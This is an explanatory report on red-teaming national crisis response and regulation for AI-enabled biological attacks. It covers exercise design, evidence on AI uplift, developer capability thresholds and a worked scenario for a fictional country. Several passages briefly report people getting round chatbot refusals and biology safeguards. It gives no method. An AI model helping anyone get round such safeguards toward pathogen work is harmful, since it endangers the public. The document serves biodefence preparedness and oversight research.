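# Red-teaming national crisis response and regulation against AI-enabled biological threats

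## What is being tested, and what AI changes

Red-teaming a national crisis response means assigning people, preferably outsiders, to find out in advance where a country's plans, institutions and laws would fail in an emergency. Officials have done this for biological threats since at least 2000, mostly by talking or acting through an imagined outbreak. In more recent scenarios, someone has used an AI system to help design the pathogen or learn how to obtain and handle it. A government needs to know whether its plans would work in a real outbreak with that origin, and whether the law would have given anyone the power to stop it earlier.

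### Testing a model and testing a state

AI companies and their outside testers also use the word red-teaming for trying to get harmful help out of a model and measuring how good that help is. A February 2026 commentary from RAND, an American policy research institute, opens with an example. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container of test tubes into the office building next to the West Wing of the White House. The tubes held ingredients for a pandemic, and by his account a chatbot had supplied the recipe. His briefing was a test of the chatbot and did not show whether the officials in that building could have spotted an outbreak, agreed on its cause or got a vaccine to anyone.

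When testers red-team a state, they assume that an AI model has given an attacker harmful help. They examine the country's ministries, laboratories and laws, rather than the model, to find out whether the country could prevent the attack, detect it, decide what to do and respond.

The two activities overlap when a model test produces an alarming result and someone in government has to act on it. This happened in 2026 without a rehearsal, over hacking rather than biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that officials feared users could get round the safeguards on Claude Fable, a model that Anthropic had just released to the public, and raised their concerns through informal channels. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its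 restrictions. SecureBio tests AI models for biological risk, so it has an interest in more testing. But it leaves open who may declare that a model has crossed a biological danger line and what should happen next, and both questions deserve an answer. More careful evaluation of the model will not settle them, but an exercise in which the relevant officials have to decide might.

### The forms a test can take

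A red team is a group, preferably from outside an organisation, whose job is to find weaknesses in the organisation's plans, assumptions or rules, sometimes by playing the adversary. For example, a health ministry could give its pandemic plan to two retired hospital managers and a former intelligence analyst and ask them to find ways it could fail.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator presents a scenario in stages and decision-makers say what they would do, without deploying anything. For example, ministers might hear that forty people in two cities have the same unexplained pneumonia, then say whom they would call and what they would close. A 2025 exercise in Munich used a scenario about an AI-engineered virus.

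A functional exercise goes further because agencies activate their real command structures and communications, though they still move no people or supplies in the field. The ministry opens its emergency centre, and duty officers phone real hospitals to ask for bed numbers, which would reveal problems such as an out-of-date phone list.

A wargame adds opponents to a tabletop exercise, so at least one team is trying to make the government's choices turn out badly. Teams take turns, and each team's choice changes the situation the others face. One team might play a government deciding whether to shut its borders, while another plays an attacker prepared to make a second release and a third plays a neighbouring state that suspects a cover-up. Organisers use both labels loosely, so what the players did is a better guide to the type of exercise than the event's name.

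A regulatory stress test is a structured check of whether existing laws and regulators would prevent or contain a specified threat. It doesn't require a crisis room. Suppose a company plans to release, without safety checks, a biological design tool (an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological systems). Lawyers search existing laws for a regulator with the power to stop the release. If they find none, they have identified a gap in regulation.

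### The response chain and the regulatory chain

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory body based at the Atlantic Council, argues that a biodefence strategy has to connect prevention, deterrence, preparedness, detection, response, attribution, recovery and mitigation. For testing, it helps to divide that list at the moment the first patient falls ill.

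The response chain begins after that moment. First, a doctor, a laboratory or a sewage-monitoring station has to detect something unusual. The hospital then notifies the local authority, which notifies the national government, which notifies other countries through the World Health Organization. The next step is attribution, which means establishing whether the outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate and, if deliberate, who is responsible. Somebody with legal authority has to make decisions about travel, schools and emergency powers, usually long before attribution is finished. Medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, tests and protective devices) have to exist in sufficient quantity and reach people. Throughout the response, officials have to explain their decisions to the public while they still do not know what they are dealing with.

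Failures often occur in coordination between institutions. For example, a laboratory may identify an unusual genetic sequence while the police are investigating a break-in at a research institute, yet have no duty to tell them. Each body would pass an inspection of its own work. An exercise that tests both on the same scenario shows that this information might not be shared.

The regulatory chain covers what should have stopped the attacker beforehand. Its main links are AI developers, laboratories, suppliers of synthetic DNA, and import and export controls. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard, works through the American version and finds it weak in several places:

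- Safeguards on the most advanced AI models are mostly voluntary. The Bipartisan Commission likewise noted in July 2026 that no mandatory federal framework makes developers evaluate biological risk before a public release. That does not mean that developers face no law: California has a transparency act for frontier AI, and the EU has its AI Act.
- The Belfer Center wants a federal licensing regime for sensitive laboratory equipment, with checks on buyers, registration of owners and tracking of resales.
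- Synthesis screening, the checks by sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA on what a customer orders and who the customer is, did not bind every private seller at the time of the Belfer Center's assessment. This may already be out of date. A November 2026 roundup, Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, lists a report in *Science* on new US rules for ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts met with tempered praise.

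Border controls matter because a customer refused by sellers in one country can try a seller in another. A country with excellent domestic rules may therefore still fail the test.

International law offers limited help. RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* describes a workshop of about 25 experts held alongside the 2025 Paris AI summit, and notes that norms such as the Biological Weapons Convention took shape before current AI capabilities existed. The participants favoured "if-then" rules, in which a government decides in advance which measurable events trigger which responses, and asked for more scenario planning. Such rules need rehearsal because, without it, a government may not realise that nobody is monitoring for the triggering event.

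### What AI may change in the scenario

Steph Guerra, lead author of a 2026 RAND study of layered biosecurity measures, groups the dangers into uplift, circumvention and novelty. Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it. Circumvention means using AI to evade controls on materials. Novelty means biological designs that do not occur in nature. Guerra recommends combining nine mitigations because no single one is foolproof, which is also a reason to test the whole system of defences rather than one part of it.

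Uplift changes who the attacker in a scenario can be. Specialists see a more immediate risk from organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff than from the popular image of the attacker, a lone amateur with a chatbot, according to *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's summary of reporting in *The Guardian*. In that article, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London says that AI amplifies expertise in such organisations instead of replacing it. A test built only around the amateur would leave out insiders who already have access to a laboratory.

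An unfamiliar agent causes several problems at once. Players in an exercise may have no test for it, no stockpiled vaccine and no earlier outbreak from which to forecast its spread. Many controls also rely on lists of known dangerous organisms. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls fixed lists insufficient once novel organisms become easy to design. It also placed that ability considerably beyond the AI systems of its day, which now looks a little too optimistic. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes, sixteen of which became working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people, so the work is still some distance from a human pathogen, but exercise planners can no longer dismiss a designed virus as science fiction.

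Warning time may shrink too. The Bipartisan Commission argues that AI compresses work that once took years of specialist effort. Intelligence services can detect a large, slow weapons programme by its hiring, equipment purchases and construction, but a smaller, quicker one leaves fewer of these signs. The first sign could then be a patient, so detection would depend more on hospitals and sewage monitoring than older plans assumed.

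AI makes attribution harder and leaves some of the evidence with private companies. In an item in the Homeland Security News Wire roundup, the Commission says that AI could design agents that escape existing attribution methods, and that the United States is "still not fully ready" to determine responsibility for the next attack. The best record of what a suspect was planning may be a chat log on a company's servers. Digi24 reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September 2026 in which researchers in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude chatbot for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some had found ways around the restrictions after Claude refused them. Legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the logs alone did not show bad intent. An exercise can test who in government would receive such a report, what law would let an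 investigator demand the logs, and how many days that would take if the company were in another country. It should also include the case where no logs exist because the attacker downloaded an open model and ran it at home. In the Commission's view, developers also need threat information from the government to build meaningful safeguards.

AI can help defenders work faster by finding unusual patterns in disease data and shortening the search for a drug or vaccine. According to the Hindustan Times, Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in November 2026 to speed up the development of medicines and vaccines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. The lab has £100 million of public funding and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. A scenario that gives AI to the attacker but not to the health service would be unfair, but one in which AI delivers a vaccine in a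 week would be worse, because a promising design still has to go through animal studies, human trials and manufacturing.

### The evidence on uplift in late 2026

There is little public evidence of misuse. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own. In a 2025 Indian case described by Digi24, police suspected a doctor and others of using chatbots to look for information on the toxin ricin, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them. Evidence about the risk therefore comes mostly from experiments and developers' own assessments.

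Many of the experiments take place entirely on a computer. The Bipartisan Commission cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had an advanced AI model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave written questions to ten people without a scientific background and computing tasks to 47 people with one. Such studies matter, but they don't test whether someone who can write a good plan could also carry it out.

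*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI helps people carry out the laboratory work, a randomised trial with 153 participants. Most were undergraduates, and all had almost no laboratory experience. They were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the ordinary internet, while the other 77 also had the leading large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants knew the aim of each task but got no instructions. The core sequence of three tasks represented the laboratory work of producing a virus, and its end product was a harmless virus.

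Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the sequence, a difference well within chance. The AI group succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

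The trial could have missed a real benefit to novices, so its result does not show that AI gives them no help. Hong and colleagues designed it for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculated that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of a novice's odds of finishing.

The bigger problem is that most of the models dated from the first half of 2025, and developers have released several generations since. The paper warns against using its result as an estimate of worst-case risk. But a real attacker would have had a harder time than the participants, who had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or join the steps into one project.

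A November 2026 reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), strengthens the point about age. It re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for one task, which begins with a choice that a person can make entirely at a computer. The original coding suggested that 56 people in the AI group had chosen correctly and only 12 had then succeeded at the bench, which made poor laboratory skills look like the obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had started their last attempt with a choice and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among those people was 41% (12 of 29), about twice what the original coding implied. The models had frequently given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

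That 41% is an upper bound, as they acknowledge, because the participants who chose correctly despite bad advice may simply have been more able. Better answers on a screen do not replace a second trial, and no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public yet.

The underlying disagreement is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing and find hard to write down. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together basic bench skills, which take days or weeks to learn, and the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. The trial fits this fairly well, since more than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. A government therefore cannot rely much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, though a shortage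 of expert judgement still gives it some protection.

Developers' own assessments have become more worrying. Under Anthropic's thresholds, a model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judges it short of CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It adds that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic also treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, again judges the model to be CB-1 and not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The public version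 of that model, Fable 5.1, has extra biology safeguards, while vetted users get a more permissive version.

The company made these judgments about its own products. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence behind the September judgment and found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, before either Mythos model came out. The thresholds also describe what a model could contribute, and nobody has observed a person with a basic technical background using one of these models to make a weapon.

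The trial and the system cards can both be right. Hong and colleagues measured what untrained people achieved in the lab with mid-2025 models. Anthropic is estimating what 2026 models could add for people who start with more skill or resources, and its firmest statement about Mythos 5 concerns actors with money and staff. A scenario in which a small trained team uses AI to save time therefore rests on better evidence than one built on an amateur. The choice of scenario matters a good deal for the regulatory chain, because a DNA seller's customer checks may stop a stranger with no affiliation but approve the same order from a university account, though it makes little difference to the hospital that admits the first patients.

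## How an exercise is designed, run and evaluated

In two public guides to running exercises, planners establish what officials want to find out before they choose the scenario, including the attacker. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) guide, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), covers every kind of disaster. The World Health Organization's manual for health ministries, WHO (2017), draws partly on FEMA's material. Both guides are older than today's chatbots, but most of their advice also applies to an AI-enabled outbreak.

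### Objectives and format

Senior officials pick the priorities, and a planning team turns them into a few objectives. FEMA asks for objectives that are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In its example, staff in the fictional Central City must use the city's alert system to warn the public of a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it. An evaluator can check this by timing the response. A broader objective, such as "Improve coordination between health and security agencies", gives the evaluator nothing to time or count, so almost any friendly discussion would meet it.

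In the United States, the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a cabinet-level body, sets national exercise priorities for two years at a time, according to FEMA's *National Exercise Program*, an overview of the 2021–2022 cycle. An AI-enabled outbreak would have to compete with hurricanes and cyberattacks for a place among those priorities.

FEMA and WHO both include a step in which the team reads the existing emergency plans and the reports of earlier exercises before designing a new one. This step is easy to skip, but without it the team may spend a lot of effort rediscovering a problem that was already documented. WHO also advises planners to keep the list of objectives short.

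The format depends on the objectives. FEMA's rule of thumb is to discuss a new plan, and to act out a plan when it is unclear whether people can carry it out. Besides tabletop and functional exercises, both guides describe drills and full-scale exercises, which are acted out. A drill tests a single task, such as getting a sample to the right laboratory. A full-scale exercise moves real people and equipment, and costs the most.

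WHO notes that a tabletop exercise is the only type in its manual that does not require an existing response plan. A government with no procedure for restricting an AI model during an outbreak can therefore use a tabletop exercise to work out what the procedure should be, but it can't yet run a functional exercise on that part of the response. FEMA recommends a series of exercises that grow harder over several years, so this government might first discuss who would contact an AI company, then run a drill in which someone makes the call, and only then include the company in a national exercise.

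### Exercise Polaris II

WHO organised a large functional exercise, Exercise Polaris II, on 22 and 23 April 2026. WHO's *Countries showcase global health emergency response and coordination capacities* (2026) reports that over 600 specialists from 26 countries and areas took part, along with 25 partner organisations. They responded to a fictional outbreak that had spread across 27 countries and that WHO, in the scenario, had declared an international emergency. The cause was an invented bacterium, according to a WHO press release carried in *Practicing today for tomorrow’s emergencies* by EMPHNET, a public health network for the Eastern Mediterranean. The first Polaris exercise, in April 2025, used an invented virus and involved more than 15 countries, according to Saudi Medical Journal's *WHO brings countries together to test collective pandemic response* (2025).

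WHO calls Polaris II only a simulation exercise, but it fits the definition of a functional exercise because countries activated their own emergency structures. Malaysia's team worked from the health ministry's crisis centre and had to manage simulated staff shortages in clinics and laboratories. Brunei tested its airport-linked disease surveillance, then reviewed its monitoring of travellers with neighbouring countries.

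The Pan American Health Organization's *The Region of the Americas continues to strengthen its pandemic response capacity* (2026) gives the order of events. On the first day, teams read reports of the outbreak, activated their emergency centres and worked out where they would run short of staff. On the second day, they called up reserves, asked for outside help and joined a conference of global leaders. In Ghana, about 30 public health professionals took part under an incident manager, according to WHO's *Ghana strengthens pandemic preparedness through global simulation exercise*.

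Polaris II involved 600 experts across 26 countries, an average of about 23 per country. It therefore tested the people who would coordinate a response, and probably did not reach far into the hospitals and police forces they would coordinate. It also did not test the response to an AI-enabled attack. In the WHO and PAHO accounts, nobody investigates whether someone caused the outbreak, and AI appears only as a tool for organising emergency staff.

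### The script and the people who run it

A scenario should be plausible, and hard enough that the players could fail. The planners write down the fixed facts of the invented event in a document that FEMA calls the ground truth, and one person has the job of keeping those facts consistent during play. If two controllers give two ministries different incubation periods, the ministries will disagree about quarantine, and the evaluators may blame them in the after-action report for a failure that the organisers caused.

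The injects go into a timeline, the Master Scenario Events List. Each entry gives the time in the scenario, the supposed sender, the player who receives the message, the action the planners expect and the objective the entry tests. Writing down the expected action beforehand makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the players did was acceptable. Since an outbreak lasts for months and an exercise for a day or two, organisers use what WHO calls time-jumps, which advance the scenario by days or weeks between moves.

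If players don't do what the script needs, controllers can send a contingency inject, an extra prompt that gives them another chance. For example, if the health ministry should have called the police by noon and hasn't, a controller posing as a journalist can ring the ministry to ask about the police investigation. Once an official calls the police, play can continue. The evaluator has to record that the call came only after a prompt, because otherwise the report would wrongly describe the two agencies as having worked well together.

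Players do the jobs they would do in a real emergency. In a functional exercise, controllers replace the facilitator and deliver the injects. A simulation cell, a room of people with telephones and email accounts, plays every absent organisation, such as a foreign government. Evaluators take notes against a guide that lists each task and the time allowed for it.

Planners normally don't take part as players because they already know the scenario. FEMA lets organisers who are short of staff use one person as both controller and evaluator. This saves money, but the person who prompted the players then evaluates their response, and the saving doesn't seem worth that in a test of national importance.

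### Choices that decide what officials can learn

Two exercises with the same scenario can produce very different evidence depending on how the organisers set them up, including how much warning they give. Players usually know the date and attend a briefing, though FEMA's written plan for players in an acted-out exercise leaves out the scenario. An exercise announced in advance shows how an agency performs when its best people are at their desks and have the plan fresh in their minds. To find out whether anyone answers the duty phone at three in the morning, organisers can call without warning.

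Surprise exercises are hard to fit into ministers' diaries, and somebody may mistake the invented outbreak for a real one. FEMA therefore wants a label on every exercise message and a procedure for stopping the exercise if a real emergency interrupts. A reasonable compromise is to tell ministers in advance but surprise the laboratories and duty officers.

Organisers must also choose between real office-holders and stand-ins. Only the serving health minister can show how she handles conflicting advice, and she takes the experience back to her office. Former officials can spare a whole day and may speak more freely. A research institute may have to use stand-ins. RAND, for example, has staged simulated White House meetings on an AI-generated virus, but it cannot summon a cabinet. If stand-ins struggle with a decision, that is decent evidence that the decision is hard, but much weaker evidence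 about whether the present government is ready to make it.

A fixed script gives every group of players the same events, which allows a fair comparison between teams or between years. However, only a live adversary team can exploit a player's mistake. If ministers accuse a foreign state too early, for example, the team can release forged evidence that supports the accusation and watch them become more committed to it. But the results then depend partly on how inventive the adversary team was that day. Outside red teams, which are part of Britain's reforms after Covid-19, can also look for weaknesses in a written plan before it is tested in an exercise.

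If planners fix the number of cases for every move in advance, the death toll is the same whether players close schools on day 10 or day 18. With an epidemic model that responds to their decisions, delay leads to more deaths, but the results depend on the modeller's assumptions about what works. If the model assumes that closing schools halves transmission, a fall in cases after the players close schools is no evidence that the policy would work. It is fairer to judge players on when they decided, and on what information, than on the simulated death toll.

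### What delay costs

A simple calculation is enough to put a price on delay. Suppose cases double at a steady rate. If there are N cases today, there will be 2N after one doubling time and 4N after two, so in general:

cases = N × 2^(delay / doubling time)

If cases double every four days, an eight-day delay allows two doublings. A government that could have started its response with 100 cases instead starts with 400.

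The effects of delays in different offices multiply. Suppose cases double every four days. If a laboratory holds a result for two days, cases grow by a factor of about 1.4, and if the cabinet then takes six days to decide, they grow by a further factor of about 2.8. Together that is the same fourfold increase as a single eight-day delay would cause. The laboratory's two days add roughly 40% to the number of cases at every later stage, though the laboratory may think they hardly mattered.

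The answer depends heavily on the doubling time, which nobody knows well at the start of an outbreak of a new disease. An eight-day delay multiplies cases by more than six if they double every three days, but only by two if they double every eight. The formula stops working once many people have become immune or changed their behaviour, so it suits the early weeks. It includes the cases that exist when the response starts, but not those that occur while the response takes effect.

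Public health agencies can measure these delays against the 7-1-7 target, which allows seven days from the start of an outbreak to detect it, one day after detection to notify the public health authorities, and seven days after notification to complete the first response measures. Evaluators can score all three intervals in an exercise because the planners have written the outbreak's start date into the ground truth. In a real outbreak, investigators have to reconstruct that date afterwards, often with some guesswork.

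Even a country that meets the 7-1-7 target may face a large outbreak, because cases that double every four days grow about 13-fold in the 15 days it allows. An outbreak that began with one infected person would reach about 13 cases, which health workers can probably manage, but an attack that infected 40 people on the first day would lead to around 540. An exercise about a deliberate release should therefore treat 7-1-7 as a minimum. The target also sets no deadlines for police work or for dealings with an AI company, so planners have to set those themselves.

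### What an AI-enabled scenario adds

The most obvious participant to add is an AI developer. If the simulation cell played the company, the planners would be making up answers to some of the questions the exercise ought to settle, such as how long the company keeps chat records, who can release them on a Sunday, and whether it can block a particular kind of request in one country. Only the staff who do those jobs are likely to know the answers.

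In FEMA's standard extent of play agreement, each organisation writes down what it will do during an exercise. A company could sign one too, but it would have interests to protect. Its staff may be slow to admit a weakness in front of a regulator and two competitors, and they will also see the government's weaknesses. Having the company join by telephone from its own offices reduces both problems and is closer to what would happen in a real emergency.

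Investigators need the company to preserve its records at once and hand them over later, which may take two separate legal orders. If the company is abroad, they may also need help from another government. Players in a discussion tend to say they would "get the logs". A good facilitator then asks which law they would use and who would sign the order. The company may well cooperate voluntarily, and players should be free to ask it to, but the evaluator should note that the plan relied on goodwill.

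Restricting a model already in use is harder than refusing to approve a new one, because people depend on it. An exercise could recreate the rush that Anthropic reportedly faced over Claude Fable, but with hospitals using the model to cope with the outbreak. The players would have to choose between closing some accounts, blocking biological questions for everyone and switching off the whole service. Another version could involve an open model that thousands of people have already downloaded. No order can recall those copies, and it would be useful to measure how long ministers spend trying to find a way.

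Attribution should stay uncertain for most or all of the exercise. The ground truth includes the cause of the outbreak, but planners don't have to reveal it to the players. They can provide conflicting evidence, such as a worrying chat log and a genetic analysis that fits a natural origin. In some versions the outbreak should be natural and the log should belong to an innocent researcher, because officials will learn to assume an attack if every exercise about AI involves one.

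FEMA says that a scenario should include the technical details needed to depict events accurately. For a biological attack, somebody has to decide which details those are. Officials need to know how ill people become, how quickly the disease spreads and whether existing tests, drugs and vaccines work. They don't need to know how anyone made the pathogen or got past an AI model's safeguards, so planners can leave that out altogether, which is safer than writing it down and classifying it.

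FEMA's guide has fairly conventional rules for protecting the information that remains secret. Organisers mark sensitive documents and control who receives them. If an exercise mixes classified and unclassified information, each gets its own control cell, with a firewall between the two. Press releases omit the type of threat, and reporters stay out of any sensitive discussion.

Planners should include the obstacles that secrecy could create in a real investigation. For example, the police may have classified evidence, while the laboratory director who could interpret it has no security clearance. Officials can also use secrecy to hide embarrassing findings. They would have less excuse to withhold everything if the findings were split into a public report on decisions and delays and a restricted annex on specific vulnerabilities.

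### A worked example

Norvia is a hypothetical country with a parliamentary government and no large AI company of its own. Its cabinet office plans a two-day functional exercise. The main objective is for the cabinet to decide on public health measures within five days, in scenario time, of the first laboratory report, with health and police officials working from the same facts.

In the ground-truth document, a small group with laboratory training caused the outbreak and used a foreign company's chatbot to save time. The document describes the pathogen only by its effects. The first infections occur on day 0. By day 6 there are 50 cases, most of them undiagnosed, and cases double every four days until the players act. Ministers know only the date of the exercise, and the laboratory duty officers don't know even that. The AI company's staff take part from their own offices.

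| Inject | Decision forced | Office responsible | Legal power needed | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Day 6.** A hospital laboratory cannot identify a genetic sequence found in nine pneumonia patients. | Whether to raise a national alert before anyone knows the cause | Head of the public health institute | A duty to report unknown agents as well as listed diseases, and permission to share patient data | The institute alerts the health ministry and the police within one day. |
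| **Day 8.** The AI company reports that it closed the account of a user in the same city who had asked about work with viruses. | Whether to open a criminal investigation and demand the records | Chief prosecutor | Orders to preserve and disclose records, with a way to enforce them abroad | The company confirms within four hours that it has preserved the records. The prosecutor has them, or a written refusal, within two days. |
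| **Day 10.** Police suspect an attack, scientists favour a natural origin, and a newspaper reports an "AI virus". | Whether to close schools and limit gatherings while the cause is in dispute | Prime minister and cabinet | Emergency health powers that apply whatever the cause | The cabinet decides within one day. Its public statement separates facts from suspicions. |
| **Day 12.** The company finds that other users can get round the same safeguard. Norvia's hospitals use the model to plan staffing. | Whether to restrict the model, and for whom | Technology minister | A power to restrict an AI service already in use, including a foreign one | The minister names a legal basis and acts within 12 hours. Hospitals still have a working system. |

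The day 6 inject meets the detection part of the 7-1-7 target with a day to spare. The institute then has until day 7 to notify the ministry, and the country has until day 14 to complete its first response measures. The planners are mainly testing whether Norvia's reporting rules cover a disease that has no name yet. If the law only lists known diseases, a cautious laboratory director could comply with it without telling anyone.

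On day 8, the prosecutor has a reason to investigate but no proof. The closed account might belong to a vaccine researcher. Evaluators should check whether she passes the information to the health institute the same day, even though she can't yet tell whether it matters. If she keeps it to herself, a controller can wait until the next morning to send a contingency inject, and the evaluator records the lost time.

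The delay calculation matters for the cabinet's decision on day 10, when there are 100 cases. If the cabinet waits for the police and the scientists to agree, and that takes until day 18, the response starts with 400 cases and four days after the 7-1-7 deadline. The reasons for closing schools or keeping them open are much the same whether the bacterium or virus came from an animal or a laboratory. The origin matters more for the police and for estimating the chance of a second release.

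On day 12, the players will most likely be unable to name a law that lets the government switch off the model. The technology minister may turn to the prosecutor, who turns to the health minister, who suggests asking the company to do it voluntarily. The players would then fail by the measure in the table, but the exercise would still have been useful, because the cabinet office would have found the gap before a real emergency. If a lawyer does find such a law, the next problem is the hospitals' staffing system. The deadlines of four and 12 hours are fictional, like Norvia, and a real government would have to debate its own.

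### From the debrief to the next test

Immediately after play, the players meet for a debrief, known as a hotwash, to say what went well and what did not. Memories are fresh, but people are tired and their bosses may be in the room. Organisers should be wary of the mood at this stage. WHO reports that after Polaris II, Ghana's director of public health said he was convinced the country was ready for any outbreak, but a two-day exercise with about 30 people could not establish that. PAHO quotes a more useful comment from an official in Paraguay's health ministry, who said the region needed early warnings that reach the public before an emergency grows, and common standards for surveillance in local communities.

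The evaluators and controllers then hold their own debrief and reconstruct a timeline of who knew what, and when. They compare it with what the plans required and look for the cause of each difference. FEMA calls this root cause analysis, which in practice means asking why several times. Suppose Norvia's prosecutor received the chat records on day 13, three days late. The company had rejected her first request because it cited a law that covers only telephone companies, and she had cited that law because it was the one printed on the standard form. A recommendation to "improve communication with AI companies" would have seemed plausible, but it would not have corrected the form.

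These findings go into a draft after-action report. Under FEMA's procedure, senior leaders in the participating organisations review and confirm the draft, then everyone meets to try to agree on the findings, the corrective actions, who is responsible for each action, and the deadlines. People are more likely to carry out changes they helped to write. But the procedure also gives an agency that performed badly a say in how the report describes its performance. The final version goes to planners, participants and others "as appropriate", which doesn't oblige anybody to publish it. Evaluators from outside government could help, especially if they are allowed to record disagreements in the report.

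The improvement plan lists the corrective actions, which FEMA wants to be as specific and measurable as the original objectives. FEMA's own example falls short of this standard. In it, Central City's agencies are confused about who does what in a chemical spill, so the city will hold a seminar, with deadlines for planning it and for identifying whom to invite. The city could meet every deadline without making its agencies any less confused.

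Norvia could do better by tying the action to a result. The justice ministry would replace the form by 1 March. On an unannounced day in April, a prosecutor would run an inexpensive drill, using the new form to request the records of a fictitious account. The ministry would close the action only if the company handed them over within two days. The day 12 problem will take longer to fix because parliament may have to pass a law, so the plan needs a named minister and a temporary arrangement with the company.

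FEMA tells organisations to track corrective actions until they are complete and to identify which ones need another exercise to confirm them. A good retest keeps the task and its time limit but changes the scenario, so that players can't rely on remembering the answer. Researchers have also studied whether this kind of practice improves the response to a real outbreak.

WHO says that the 2026 Polaris exercise built on countries' recommendations from the first one, that its findings will go into a consolidated after-action report, and that more exercises will follow. Because the second exercise involved more countries and used a bacterium instead of a virus, evaluators would need to time a country on the same task in both years, such as filling a given number of laboratory posts, to tell whether it has improved.

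## TOPOFF and Dark Winter: American bioterrorism exercises of 2000 and 2001

Two American exercises held before the anthrax letters of 2001 tested how a government would handle a biological attack. In TOPOFF, in May 2000, working officials in Denver responded to a simulated outbreak of plague. In Dark Winter, in June 2001, a group of mostly former officials played the National Security Council during a smallpox epidemic. Dark Winter became much more famous, although its most frightening number depended on an assumption that fits poorly with the history of smallpox.

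### TOPOFF: plague in Denver

Congress directed the Justice Department to hold TOPOFF (short for "top officials"), according to *A Plague on Your City* (Inglesby, Grossman and O'Toole, 2001). The exercise took place in three cities, with the simulated biological attack in Denver.

*Lessons Learned from a Full-Scale Bioterrorism Exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes the Denver part of TOPOFF from inside Colorado's health department. From 20 to 23 May, local, state and federal officials worked with staff at three real hospitals, while controllers simulated 13 more. In the scenario, attackers had secretly released plague bacteria at the city's performing arts centre three days earlier. Participants interviewed patients, analysed laboratory specimens, drafted executive orders and packed mock antibiotics, doing much of the work that players in a tabletop exercise only discuss.

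The exercise was meant to be a surprise, and PR News' *Federal Terrorism Drill Tests The Limits of Crisis Plans In Three Markets* reported beforehand that participants did not know the date. But Hoffman and Norton say they knew the probable weekend and the possible agents, and spent about eight weeks preparing. The department recruited 25 of its employees into response teams and fitted out a command centre. Westword's *A Plague on All Your Houses* reports that Richard Hoffman, the state's chief medical officer, told a local newspaper he expected anthrax or plague. Denver's results therefore show what a health department could do with two months' notice, and it still had serious problems.

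By the end of the first day, hospitals had reported 783 cases and 123 deaths. By the end of the third day, the totals were 3,700 cases and 950 deaths, and at least 780 patients had caught the disease from someone else. Colorado detected the outbreak without much difficulty but struggled to keep counting cases, because the hospital staff who normally report infections were busy with other work.

Antibiotics can protect people who have been near a plague patient, so the governor's expert committee had to decide who would get them. It could give them only to patients' close contacts, or also to all health workers, emergency crews and their families to keep those workers on the job. The committee chose the wider group, but not unanimously.

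Hospitals had too many patients and too few rooms to isolate anyone, and the health department had too few trained people to trace contacts. In response, the state ordered everyone in metropolitan Denver, about two million people, to stay home. Officials then had to work out which workers could leave, how to protect them, and how everyone else would get food after a few days. Hoffman and Norton concluded that a blanket order was unlikely to work. They thought the most important lesson was that controlling the spread needed as much effort as treating the sick, since otherwise the hospitals would never catch up.

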